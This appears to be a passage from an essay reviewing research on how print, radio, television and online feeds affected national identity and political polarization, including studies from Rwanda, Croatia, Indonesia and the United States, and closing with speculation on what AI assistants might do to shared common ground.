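The explanation starts with publishers looking for customers. European printers had produced at least 20 million books by 1500, and they sold mainly to Latin readers, who were spread across the continent but few in number. Anderson estimates that it took about 150 years to saturate this market. Most people knew only the language they spoke at home, so publishers who wanted more buyers had to print in everyday languages. The Reformation sped up the change. Three times as many books came out in German between 1520 and 1540 as in the previous twenty years, and Martin Luther wrote a third of the German-language books sold between 1518 and 1525.

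Publishers couldn't print in every dialect because each market would have been tiny, so they merged related dialects into a much smaller number of printed languages. People who could barely follow each other's speech could now read the same page, and they gradually became aware of the many thousands of others who could read it, and of those who could not. Print also slowed changes in language, which later made nations seem ancient. It raised the standing of the dialects closest to the printed form, such as High German, while the others came to sound provincial.

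The daily newspaper gave these readers a routine. A front page might put a famine in Mali beside a murder and a speech in Paris, with nothing to connect them except the date. A reader who sees no more about Mali for months assumes that life there carries on, and Anderson thought people learned to picture their own nation in the same way. A paper is also out of date by the next day, so people read it within the same few hours. Anderson called this a "mass ceremony". Each person reads silently and alone, but she knows that others are taking part because she sees copies of the same paper on the subway and at the barber's.

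Private reading does not in itself prevent a sense of community. People read newspapers as privately as they use a chatbot, but a newspaper came out on a set date in identical copies, and an assistant's answers do not.

Much of Anderson's evidence comes from fiction. In a story that the Indonesian journalist Mas Marco Kartodikromo published in 1924, a young man in Semarang grows angry at the social system after reading that a homeless man has died at the roadside. Marco calls him "our young man" without explaining who "we" are. Anderson takes this as a sign that writer and readers already thought of themselves as one community. The story shows that a nationalist could imagine an Indonesian public, but not how many people in Java did so or that newspapers were the cause.

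### Other accounts of communication and the nation

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, had offered a broader theory in *Nationalism and Social Communication* (1953). He defined a people as a group whose members communicate with each other more effectively, and about more subjects, than with outsiders. A common language helps, but so do shared habits, markets and roads. If people leave village life for towns, wages and newspapers much faster than they adopt the state's main language, the state acquires many politically active people who do not share its language, and they may form a nation of their own. On this account, better communication can break up a country as well as unite it.

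In *Nations and Nationalism* (1983), the philosopher Ernest Gellner explained national identity mainly by industrialization. A peasant could spend his life speaking the dialect of one valley, but a factory or office worker had to follow written instructions from strangers and change jobs. Only a state could pay for schools that taught millions of people the same standard language, so states and national cultures came to depend on each other. Gellner thought the content of broadcasts hardly mattered, because only people who could follow the standard language belonged to the nation.

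*Media Events* (1992), by Daniel Dayan and Elihu Katz, is about live broadcasts of exceptional occasions, such as John F. Kennedy's funeral, the moon landing and the wedding of Prince Charles and Diana Spencer. Broadcasters dropped their normal schedules, and people gathered to watch, feeling that they should. Dayan and Katz sorted the events into contests, conquests and coronations, and argued that they renewed people's loyalty to their society and its institutions. They also recognised that this benefits the people who run those institutions.

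Michael Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2001) explains why it matters that people watch together. A public ceremony turns what happened into common knowledge, meaning that people know it and know that others know it too. Chwe, a game theorist, found support for this in advertising. Companies selling products that are worth buying only if other people buy them too, such as a new kind of computer, tended to advertise on the most popular American programmes and to pay more for each viewer they reached. Ten programmes with a million viewers each reach as many people as one programme with ten million, but their viewers can assume much less about what everyone else has seen.

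National loyalty is like those products in that people are more willing to pay taxes or accept a lost election when they expect their fellow citizens to do the same. If Chwe is right, we can learn little about an assistant's power to unite people from the size of its audience, because its users can't see each other's answers.

### Older ties, schools and armies

The sociologist Anthony Smith thought accounts like Anderson's and Gellner's made nations look too new. In *The Ethnic Origins of Nations* (1986), he argued that many nations grew out of much older communities that had a name, a story of common descent, shared memories and an attachment to a territory. Editors and broadcasters could spread such stories, but Smith doubted they could move an audience with stories that meant nothing to it.

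Anderson's own examples show how freely nationalists could reinterpret the past. Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, spoke sincerely of Indonesia's 350 years of colonial rule, although the idea of Indonesia dates from the twentieth century and the Dutch conquered most of its territory between 1850 and 1910. Prince Diponegoro, a national hero, wrote in his memoirs that he intended to conquer Java, not to free it from the Dutch. Smith's account fits the Armenians, with their own church and alphabet, much better than it fits the Indonesians.

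Other historians give more credit to schools and armies. Eugen Weber argued in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) that many people in rural France did not speak French or think of themselves as French until the late nineteenth century, when compulsory schooling, military service, roads and railways reached their villages. By then, publishers had been printing books in French for some four hundred years. In Prussia, about half of the army's private soldiers were foreigners in 1798, according to figures that Anderson cites, and the reforms of the following years made the army a national force.

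The effect of newspapers is hard to separate from the effects of schools, railways and conscription, because they often arrived together. Schools produced people who could read newspapers, railways delivered the papers, and conscription gave people a reason to follow the news. A historian who finds that French peasants felt more French in 1914 than in 1870 can't tell from that alone how much newspapers contributed.

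Anderson describes the birth of nations as a partly accidental meeting of print, capitalism and the variety of human languages. Although he is sometimes read as a technological determinist, he doesn't argue that the printing press produced nations by itself. He points out that the Chinese invented printing perhaps 500 years before it appeared in Europe, with no comparable upheaval, and he attributes the difference to the absence of capitalism in China. He also notes that the borders of printed languages often don't match those of nations. Most of Spanish America shares one language but is divided into many republics, while in some former African colonies only a tiny fraction of citizens use the national language. If he is right, we should expect the effects of assistants to depend on who runs them and what they are trying to sell, as well as on what the technology can do.

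### How hills can reveal the effect of radio

Radio lets researchers compare people who could receive a broadcast with similar people who could not, which the history of newspapers rarely allows. Comparing listeners with non-listeners is not enough to show a station's effect, because people who choose a nationalist station were probably nationalists already. Comparing places near a transmitter with places far away is not enough either, because the station's owners may have built the transmitter where they expected to find supporters.

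Hills help researchers separate the effect of radio from other differences between places. Two villages in the same district may be at the same altitude and the same distance from a transmitter, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them. Politics did not determine where the ridge is, so if the villages later differ, radio is a plausible cause. The comparison measures the effect of being able to listen, which is usually smaller than the effect on people who listen.

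Rwanda, where radio was the main source of news in 1994, is well suited to this method. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) studied Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a station founded by extremists from the Hutu majority. During that year's genocide, RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority. Yanagizawa-Drott used terrain maps to predict how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station, and compared this with the number of residents whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. There were about 77,000 prosecutions for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 for violence by other civilians.

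When RTLM's signal reached roughly another 23% of a village's area (one standard deviation), prosecutions were 12% to 13% higher. Reception of another station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect. Militia violence was also higher in villages whose neighbours could hear RTLM, probably because militias recruited there in person. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total.

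Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that radio reception does not show that RTLM had an audience. Its signal reached only a tenth of the area of the typical village, and no data exist on who listened. Danning also found that adding radio reception to Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of violence in villages left out of the calculation. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because the number of killers in a village depended on many things and a real effect of 12% could easily go undetected. But together the two objections are a good reason not to treat the figure of 51,000 as precise.

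Even if the estimate is right, it measures violence, not identity. RTLM may have persuaded some Hutu to hate their neighbours. It also made clear that the authorities would not punish killers and that Hutu who refused to take part were in danger. Someone could act on that information without feeling more Hutu.

### Radio Rwanda after the genocide

The Tutsi-led government that has ruled since 1994 used radio for nearly the opposite purpose. In the words of one senior official, "we are no longer Hutu, Tutsi or Twa—we are Rwandans". In *Erasing Ethnicity?*, Blouin and Mukand (2019) used the same hills to test whether the state station, Radio Rwanda, had helped replace ethnic identities with a national one. In 2013 and 2014 they ran experiments with 438 farmers from 52 villages, just under half of whom lived where they could receive the station. They compared villages within the same district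 and accounted for whether each had received RTLM.

The researchers could not ask people about their ethnicity because the Rwandan government typically forbids it. Instead they asked about sources of income, including a fund for genocide survivors that only Tutsi can claim. The policy is awkward because the state discourages its citizens from using ethnic categories while distributing aid according to them.

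Blouin and Mukand tested whether people sorted strangers by ethnicity without meaning to. An interviewer showed each participant photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and read out a neutral statement about each, such as that he liked long walks. A few minutes later, participants tried to match the statements to the faces. Someone who thinks of a man mainly as a Tutsi will tend to confuse him with another Tutsi. If participants made mistakes at random, about 43% would be within the same ethnic group, because three of the seven wrong photographs show men of that group. The actual share was 86%, and it was 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages with Radio Rwanda.

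In another task, participants chose five partners for a cooperative activity from people they didn't know. Those from villages with reception were 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone of the other ethnicity. Participants also played a trust game, in which one player receives roughly a day's wage and can send any part of it to a partner. The researchers double what is sent, and the partner decides how much to return. When the game was private, participants from villages with reception sent 47% more to partners of the other ethnicity than participants from villages without it did, but no more to partners of their own ethnicity.

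Critics of the Rwandan government suspect that people only pretend to get along. Rwandans have reason to pretend, because the law punishes "genocide ideology", a loosely defined offence, and the ruling party has informants in the villages. Blouin and Mukand therefore had some participants play the trust game with the amounts written on a board for everyone to see. In villages without Radio Rwanda, people sent over 25% more in public than in private, as they would if they were pretending. In villages with it, the amounts were about the same. This is good evidence that private behaviour had changed, as is the photograph test, which would be hard to fake.

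There are reasons to be cautious about the 47% increase. It is very large for a radio station, and only 242 people played the private game, not all of them with a partner of the other ethnicity. In a later phone survey of 154 participants, 42% said they listened to Radio Rwanda regularly, though others may have heard it at friends' houses. Blouin and Mukand measured how much people noticed and cared about ethnicity, not how attached they felt to Rwanda.

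Radio was only one part of the campaign. The government also rewrote textbooks, sent people to re-education camps and required citizens to work together once a month on community projects. These measures reached villages without a radio signal too, so they don't explain the difference between villages with and without one. But the broadcasts might have achieved much less on their own.

### Serbian radio in Croatia

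Radio also crosses borders and reaches people a station isn't trying to address. DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2011), in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism*, studied a part of eastern Croatia that Serbian forces had occupied in the war of the 1990s. Serbia's public radio, whose official mission includes strengthening Serbian national identity, reaches some villages there but not others, and Croats can easily understand it. The researchers took an ordinary portable radio to 139 villages and picked up the Serbian stations in 16 of them.

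In the 2007 election, extreme Croatian nationalist parties received about 7% of the vote in the area. Their share was 2.6 percentage points higher in villages with Serbian radio, after adjustment for other differences between the villages. Graffiti threatening or insulting Serbs was also more common there. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no effect, so these results probably don't just reflect other differences between villages with good and poor reception.

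Researchers interviewed 70 people on the streets of nine Croatian villages, and many of those who could receive the Serbian stations said they listened at least sometimes. Listeners tended to be fans of Serbian music. This counts against the idea that people only choose media they agree with, though these listeners seem to have tuned in for the songs and heard the politics as well.

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated what fraction of listeners the radio persuaded. In this calculation they put the rise in the extreme nationalist vote at 2.26 points. Turnout was 56.2%, so the rise amounted to 1.27% of all eligible voters. The share of people who listened to Serbian radio was 31.3 points higher where they could receive it. And 94.3% of eligible voters were open to persuasion, in the sense that they would not have voted for these parties anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore:

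0.0226 × 0.562 ÷ (0.313 × 0.943) ≈ 4.3%

If the figures are right, about one listener in 23 changed their vote. This rate is only a rough guide because the 31.3-point figure comes from the small street survey.

Sixteen villages is a small sample, and the researchers found no effect on the 2003 election in the same area, possibly because transmitters were still under repair and many residents were still in refugee camps. But a laboratory experiment makes the explanation more convincing. In the experiment, described in the study's 2012 draft, 80 Croatian students heard mixes of news and songs from Croatian radio, Serbian public radio or B92, a more neutral Serbian station. None of the news mentioned the war, although one of the songs from Serbian public radio was about a Serbian commander accused of war crimes. Students who heard Serbian public radio expressed the most hostility to Serbs, and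 those who heard B92 expressed less. The students' views of Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

### Television and village life in Indonesia

These studies of radio offer little evidence on how a new medium affects people's existing ties. The economist Benjamin Olken examined this in a 2009 study, *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, by comparing villages in the mountains of Java, where the terrain lets some places receive more television channels than others. He confirmed, as researchers did in Croatia, that better reception led people to spend more time watching and listening.

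Better television reception led villagers to take part in fewer local groups and activities, and they said they trusted other people less. It made no measurable difference to how village meetings went or how much money officials stole from a road-building project.

Olken's results complicate the view that television unifies a country, though he did not ask whether viewers felt more Indonesian. Watching the national news at home may give a villager in Java something in common with a stranger in Sumatra, but it may also take time she would have spent at a savings club with a neighbour. Assistants could similarly reduce local contact if people asked them for advice they would once have sought from a neighbour, and they would not create a national audience.

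### Football and the timing of interviews

Dayan and Katz counted great sporting contests among their media events, and football offers another way to isolate cause and effect. Depetris-Chauvin, Durante and Campante (2019), in *Building Nations Through Shared Experiences*, used surveys from countries across sub-Saharan Africa. Some people happened to be surveyed just before an official match of their national team and others just after. Interviewers didn't choose their dates around the matches, so the two groups should be much alike except that one knows the result.

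*Correction to “Building Nations through Shared Experiences”* (Campante, Depetris-Chauvin and Durante, 2024) revised several of the study's figures. Among 37,011 people interviewed within 15 days of a match, a victory made respondents 4.2 percentage points less likely to identify with their ethnic group over their nation. This 29% fall implies a drop from about 14.5% of people to just over 10%. Trust in people of other ethnicities rose by 14 points, or 30%, though fewer than 8,000 people answered that question.

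The effect was larger for victories over rivals and absent for victories in friendly matches. People who answered after a victory were about 17 points more likely to live in the countryside than those who answered before the match. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but a gap this large suggests the timing of the interviews wasn't perfectly random.

In the original analysis, only victories seemed to matter, which suggested that people wanted to be on the winning side. In the corrected data, the effect of a draw is closer to that of a victory, while the effect of a defeat is smaller. Following a match together may therefore matter even without a win, which would fit Dayan and Katz's account of televised contests, but the estimates for draws and defeats are too imprecise to settle this. The study didn't record who watched or listened, so it shows the effect of a shared national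 event, not of broadcasting in particular.

The researchers also compared countries that narrowly qualified for the Africa Cup of Nations with countries that narrowly failed to. Those that qualified had about 8% fewer violent conflicts over the next six months, an estimate revised from 9% in the original paper. In a replication with the same title, Delpeyrou and Bertoli reported 41 errors in the selection of the 109 cases behind this result. In a reply, also from 2024, Campante and colleagues argued that most of these were reasonable choices, not errors, although their correction replaced six of the cases. The finding about conflict is therefore less secure than the one about identity, which rests on thousands of interviews and changed only modestly.

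Nobody knows how long the change in identity lasts, since the surveys cover only the two weeks after each match. But the results show that people can feel more like members of a nation within days, without a government campaign or new information about its history. A cup match is a public event, and people across the country know that others know the score too.

### The same medium, opposite identities

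These results count against Gellner's view that content hardly matters. In Rwanda, RTLM and the post-genocide Radio Rwanda used radio for opposite purposes. Radio Rwanda had broadcast some propaganda against the Tutsi before the genocide, and changed its message when a different government took control.

The audience matters as well. Serbian public radio broadcast the same programmes to Serbs and Croats, and it strengthened Croatian nationalism among some Croats. Danning describes research by Maja Adena and colleagues, who found that antisemitic broadcasts on Nazi radio led to more denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a long history of antisemitism, but had the reverse effect where such hostility had been rare. Some studies find no effect, including one by Charles Crabtree and colleagues, who found that access to West German television made no difference to protests in East Germany.

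The evidence supports a limited version of Anderson's claim. Mass media can change how strongly people feel they belong to a nation or an ethnic group, sometimes quickly. But most of the clearest cases come from places that had recently been at war or where a government controlled the station. Blouin and Mukand also note that partisan media have at best modest effects on voting in competitive democracies. Radio therefore may not have strengthened national feeling as much in Denmark as it did in Rwanda.

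The role of governments also limits what we can learn about assistants from these cases. Radio Rwanda aimed to build a shared Rwandan identity, and Serbia's public radio aimed to strengthen Serbian identity. A company that sells the same assistant in a hundred countries has no comparable aim, and it would lose customers if it tried to make them all feel American. Such an assistant might weaken national identity through neglect, but the radio studies don't test this because they compare places that received a nationalist message with places that did not.

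### The years of network news

In the United States, by contrast, commercial networks supplied the common ground without orders from the state. In the mid-1960s, about 90% of the television sets in use at the dinner hour were tuned to the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC, and a decade later 75% were. Matthews was referring to this period when he called television a converging medium.

Those percentages are shares of the sets that were switched on. If half the country's sets were on at that hour, 90% of them would be 45% of all sets. Many viewers also had little choice, since in many places every channel they could receive was showing the news. People who watched for lack of an alternative still learned what had happened that day and could assume that their colleagues had too, though they may not have cared much about the news. The audience had begun to shrink before cable television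 was widespread.

Americans were still divided when they shared a common source of news. The 1960s brought the uprising in the Watts district of Los Angeles, bitter conflict over the Vietnam War, and the murders of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy. In 1968 George Wallace, a segregationist running against both main parties, won five states and 13.5% of the vote. Americans could watch the same pictures from Vietnam or Selma and end up furious with each other. Republicans and Democrats disliked each other less than they do now, but both parties then contained liberals and conservatives, so it is hard to know how much television reduced that dislike.

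The networks also chose whose concerns counted as national news. In 1968 the Kerner Commission, which President Lyndon Johnson had appointed to investigate the riots, concluded that journalists reported on the country from a white point of view, and that fewer than one in twenty people in editorial jobs were Black. Chander's complaint about a "Daily Them" applies to these broadcasts. Black Americans watched them and so shared the common ground, but they mainly saw themselves presented as a problem for other people to discuss.

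The philosopher Nancy Fraser developed this criticism into a theory in her 1990 essay *Rethinking the Public Sphere*. She was responding to Jürgen Habermas, who had described how citizens in eighteenth-century Europe began meeting in places such as coffee houses to debate public affairs as equals. Fraser pointed out that this public had excluded women and working people, and that formal equality did not remove the advantages of those who already knew how to speak and be listened to. She argued that when there is only one public, subordinate groups have nowhere to work out what they want to say.

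Such groups have therefore often built "subaltern counterpublics", arenas where they develop their own account of their interests. Her main example is the American feminist movement of the late twentieth century, with its journals, bookshops, publishers, conferences and festivals. Women in the movement coined terms such as "sexual harassment" and "date rape" for experiences that had lacked a name, then took those terms to the wider public. In 1970, a feminist newsletter would have slightly lowered a measure of common ground, because its readers knew things that other people didn't, but it eventually gave the whole country new things to talk about.

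Fraser recognised that some counterpublics are undemocratic or hostile to equality, but she said they let people withdraw and regroup before they argue with everyone else. An assistant might help someone withdraw, since a woman can describe her boss's behaviour in private and learn that there is a legal term for it. But the women who read the same newsletters could also find each other and organise.

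Anderson's Indonesian readers fit Fraser's description too. Dutch censors could read Marco's story about the young man in Semarang, but the "our" in "our young man" did not include them. A colonial official in 1924 might well have complained that newspapers like Marco's were dividing the public of the Dutch East Indies, but Indonesians now see those newspapers as part of how their nation began.

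## Did cable television, the web and personalized feeds divide people?

Cable gave other options to Americans who had watched the evening news only because nothing else was on. In *News vs. Entertainment* (2005), the political scientist Markus Prior argued that people who preferred entertainment would switch to it, learn less about politics and vote less, while people who liked news would learn more and vote more.

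Prior surveyed 2,358 randomly chosen US residents in 2002 and interviewed 1,650 of them again in 2003. They ranked their favourite kinds of television programme from a list of ten. Only 5% put news first, and half neither ranked it in their top four nor said they disliked it. Among people with neither cable nor home internet access, liking news made little difference to how much they knew about politics a year later. Among people with both, those who liked news most knew about 27% more than those who disliked it, after he accounted for what they knew at the start. The knowledge gap between the most and least educated was about 9%.

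Voting followed a similar pattern. Among people who ranked news in their top three, access to cable and the internet raised the estimated chance of voting in 2002 from about 65% to 82%. Among people who were indifferent to news or disliked it, the chance fell from about 69% to 64%. Most of the gap came from news fans voting more, although Prior's account of how American elections changed depends more on the people who stopped voting.

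He set out that account in *Post-Broadcast Democracy* (2007) and summarised it in a later review. Suppose a town has 30 loyal Democrats, 30 loyal Republicans and 40 people who switch between the parties. If all of them vote, 60% of the voters are loyal partisans. If cable draws 20 of the switchers away from the news and they stop voting, 60 of the 80 remaining voters are loyal partisans, or 75%, so the election becomes more partisan even though nobody has changed their opinion.

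Prior (2013), in *Media and Political Polarization*, finds that partisan voting was already rising as cable spread in the 1970s, when cable carried no news channels. Fox News and MSNBC did not start until the 1990s. Prior therefore blames sport and film channels such as ESPN and HBO more than Fox. Arceneaux (2014), in *Why you shouldn't blame polarization on partisan news*, adds that Congress had begun to polarize well before partisan channels appeared.

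The partisan channels also had small audiences. Fox News averaged about two million viewers in prime time, or 0.7% of the population. Prior found some evidence that politically involved Americans had become more polarized, but no firm evidence that partisan media had made ordinary Americans more partisan. Partisan media could still have had an indirect effect, because the involved minority includes the people who give money, campaign and choose candidates. But in Prior's account, the main loss was of common ground, and it happened because people had different interests, whatever their politics.

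### How separate were online audiences?

Sunstein and Pariser feared that the web would divide readers by their politics as well. Gentzkow and Shapiro tested this in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline* (2010), using an isolation index borrowed from research on racial segregation. They calculated the conservative share of each outlet's audience, leaving out people who called themselves middle of the road. A person's conservative exposure is the average of those shares across the outlets she uses. The index is the average exposure of conservatives minus the average exposure of liberals. It would be 100 if conservatives read only one site and liberals read only another, and 0 if everyone read the same site.

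For online news in 2009, the average conservative's exposure was 60.6% and the average liberal's was 53.1%, so the index was 7.5. The economists calculated it for other settings too:

| Setting | Isolation index |
|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Online news | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplaces | 16.8 |
| Neighbourhoods | 18.7 |
| Families | 24.3 |
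| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

Online audiences overlapped so much because most people read a few large, fairly centrist sites, and because readers of extreme sites read widely. For example, visitors to the conservative broadcaster Rush Limbaugh's site were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site.

These results go against the idea of sealed bubbles, but they also show that online news was about four times as segregated as the broadcast news it was helping to replace. The comparison with friends and family is rough because it relies on 1,347 people's estimates of how many of their acquaintances were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. The estimates leave out people with mild views, which probably makes private life look more divided than it is. Most news sites in 2009 also showed every visitor much the same front page.

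More recent research on Twitter, now X, gave a similar result. Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matched about 950,000 accounts to voter records. For each person, they compared the share of fellow partisans among the 1,000 nearest voters with the share among the accounts the person followed. The median Democrat's share was 71% nearby and 66% online, and the median Republican's was 57% nearby and 51% online. Only Republicans over 60 had a larger share of fellow partisans online than nearby.

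People don't talk to everyone who lives near them or see every post from the accounts they follow. The medians also don't reflect the minority whose online networks were echo chambers. At the 90th percentile, Republicans were more isolated online than offline. But a typical user would not have met more people from the other party by giving up Twitter for the company of neighbours.

### Who became more polarized

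Polarization in the United States grew most among the people who used the internet least, which suggests that the internet was not its main cause. In a 2017 study that they summarised for the Cato Institute, Levi Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined eight measures of polarization, such as how rarely people split their vote between parties, into one index, which had risen 28% in 20 years. It rose twice as much among Americans aged 65 and over as among those aged 18 to 39, although the older group used social media about a third as much. Americans who were unlikely to have internet access also polarized more than those who were likely to have it.

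This is strong evidence against the internet as the main cause, but it does little to rule out media in general, because older Americans also watch the most television news. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro later compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. In 1978, the average American partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other on a 100-point scale, and by 2020 the gap was 56.3 points. Affective polarization grew more slowly in five of the other countries and fell in six, including Britain, Sweden and Germany. It was weakly or negatively related to the share of people who got their news online. It rose more where politicians had polarized, where the non-white share of the population had grown and where private 24-hour news channels had multiplied.

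Twelve countries are too few to separate these causes, and some of the data fit the view that the internet contributed. After 2000, as internet use spread, affective polarization rose in every country except Britain and Germany. But the internet reached all twelve, so it can't by itself explain why polarization rose so much faster in the United States than in Norway.

### Why sceptics think identity comes first

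Sceptics explain these patterns by arguing that people's political loyalties determine their media use more than the reverse. Prior's review describes party loyalty as very stable. When people's view on an issue conflicts with their party's, they usually change the view, especially if they don't care much about the issue. The main exceptions were white Southern conservatives who left the Democrats over civil rights and people who changed party over abortion, who cared enough about those issues to overcome their loyalty.

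People also discount what a source tells them when they recognise it as hostile, and those who know a lot about politics can think of counter-arguments. So a conservative channel mostly reaches people who are already conservative, and the few liberals who watch it seldom believe it.

Dan Williams, the philosopher who expects assistants to restore the influence of experts, applied a similar argument to social media in an October 2025 essay republished by Public Seminar. He thinks the platforms mostly revealed opinions that were already popular but that editors had kept out of the mainstream. He cites research suggesting that conspiracy theories are no more common than they used to be. In many Western countries, voters are also much more conservative than politicians on immigration and crime, so a medium without gatekeepers was likely to help right-wing populists. On this view, people who blame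 algorithms are avoiding the uncomfortable thought that their fellow citizens disagree with them.

Williams's argument leaves more room for social media to affect politics than it seems to. Williams says that social media "normalizes" popular ideas, because people discover how many others share them. This common knowledge can change politics even if nobody's private opinion changes. Someone who has always resented immigration but thought she was alone may join a party once she learns that others agree with her.

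Sceptics also point to a long record of false alarms about new media. NatCen's *Scrolling politics*, a report on the British Social Attitudes survey, recalls fears that newspapers would encourage vigilantes and that television would erode trust. However, people also worried that radio would spread propaganda, and in Rwanda it did. Olken also found less trust in Javanese villages with better television reception.

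NatCen's findings support the sceptics on polarization but not on trust. Among people who got most of their political news from social media, 26% held strongly left-wing or right-wing views, compared with 32% of people who relied on other sources. But 32% of the social media group had little trust in the courts, compared with 26% of the others. Social media users were much younger and less interested in politics, so neither gap measures the effect of social media.

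### Experiments that changed the feed

Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who sees what. During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. These users saw very different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization. Related research found no effect on polarization when people saw fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook. Studies of YouTube's recommendations and Google's search engine found little evidence of filter bubbles.

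*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research and reports an experiment that complicates it. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid US users of X to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or a chronological one showing posts from accounts they followed. Of the 4,965 people who finished the study, 76% had previously used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the experiment turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

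Turning it off had no detectable effect on people's politics, but turning it on moved them to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation and immigration, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Neither change affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

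The researchers think the difference arose from the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed newcomers posts by conservative activists, and some users followed those activists. Someone who later returned to the chronological feed would still see their posts. If the same happened on Facebook, turning off the algorithm in 2020 was too late to reveal its earlier effects.

This is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but the key result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study. They were older and better educated than other users, and may have reacted differently. The effects were modest, at about an eighth of a standard deviation for all the policy and news questions combined, and seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. If Democrats' views stayed the same while others moved right, the parties would have ended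 up slightly further apart, even though the feed favoured conservative posts for everyone.

In a separate experiment on X, researchers used a browser extension to move posts that expressed contempt for opponents or for democracy up or down in people's feeds. This also changed users' affective polarization, or hostility between the parties. Gauthier and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook became less polarized. Deactivating accounts before the 2020 election reduced self-reported support for Trump, but not by enough to pass the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

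### Evidence that the internet divided people

The wider literature supports the sceptics less than the Meta studies do. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that most research linked heavy use of digital media to more polarization. Most studies designed to establish causes also found that internet and social media use increased polarization in established democracies.

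The economist Ro'ee Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. Over two months, people who saw news from the other side's outlets came to dislike that side less. Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm tended to show people fewer posts from such outlets even after they had subscribed, which is close to what Pariser feared. But another experiment, which showed Twitter users opposing views, made them more polarized. Levy's participants saw news reports, which may provoke people less than their opponents' opinions do.

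In *Mobile Internet and the Rise of Communitarian Politics*, Marco Manacorda, Guido Tabellini and Andrea Tesei compared European municipalities as mobile internet coverage spread between 2007 and 2017. Coverage increased support for right-wing populist parties, mainly in poorer areas, and strengthened nationalist attitudes and dislike of minorities. This is the most relevant result here for shared political identity because the internet seems to have strengthened some people's attachment to the nation while narrowing their idea of who belonged to it, a change that a measure of common ground would not detect.

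Social media can also give people a sense of belonging. *Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* tracked the same people over time and found that Twitter use was associated with slightly higher affective polarization (by 0.03 standard deviations) and a stronger sense of belonging to a community (by 0.11 standard deviations). People felt they belonged to an online community rather than a country, and the study can't show that Twitter caused either change, since people may open Twitter when politics has already upset them.

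### What short experiments can miss

An experiment compares people who live in the same society, so it can't detect changes that affect all of them. Suppose a platform makes each user one point more hostile through what she reads there, and makes everyone four points more hostile because politicians and journalists adopt the style that does well on it. If researchers switch off the feed for half their participants, that half will still be four points more hostile than without the platform, and the other half will be five points more hostile. The experiment will show an effect of one point when the true effect on users is five.

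Boxell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their work on age, but argue that the indirect effect would have to be very large compared with the direct one. Even a very large indirect effect would not explain the gap if it reached everyone equally, because the total effect on young people would still be larger. Older people would have to be more susceptible or more exposed to it. That is conceivable, since journalists pick up stories from social media and older people see them on television, but nobody has shown that it explains the gap.

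The short length of the experiments is another limit. The American partisan gap grew by 28.9 points on a 100-point scale between 1978 and 2020, or about 0.7 points a year. At that rate it would grow by less than 0.1 points in seven weeks, which is too little for an experiment on 5,000 people to detect reliably. A feed could therefore in principle have caused the entire rise without showing up in a study like the one on X. This assumes that hostility builds up evenly, and people might react faster to a sudden change of feed. But a finding of no effect over seven weeks is still much weaker evidence about four decades than it looks. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* gives a similar explanation for why party loyalty did not move, which is that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues.

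These experiments also measured attitudes one person at a time, whereas common ground depends on how much people have seen the same things. On X, posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one, which suggests that users lost some shared news. But the average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, so the algorithm may also have given users more viral posts in common. The researchers didn't measure how much any two users' feeds overlapped.

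Sceptics can fairly reply that if every finding of no effect is put down to hidden effects on society, no evidence could ever clear a medium of blame. Longer comparisons between places are the best way to address this problem, but their results are mixed. The spread of mobile internet in Europe seems to have changed politics, while the comparison of twelve countries found no clear link between online news and affective polarization.

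### From feeds to assistants

Prior's finding about choice is probably the part of this history that applies most to assistants, because an assistant that answers only what people ask gives them even less political news by accident than cable did. The additional loss may be small, though, because the people least interested in politics had already stopped watching the news.

The audiences of AI assistants overlap, as Gentzkow and Shapiro found that online news audiences did. Most people who use assistants use ChatGPT, and many use more than one, just as readers of partisan sites also visited mainstream ones. But the isolation index would be misleading for assistants because it assumes that people who visit the same outlet find roughly the same things there. If every liberal and conservative in the country used only ChatGPT, the index would be zero, even if no two people ever read the same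 answer.

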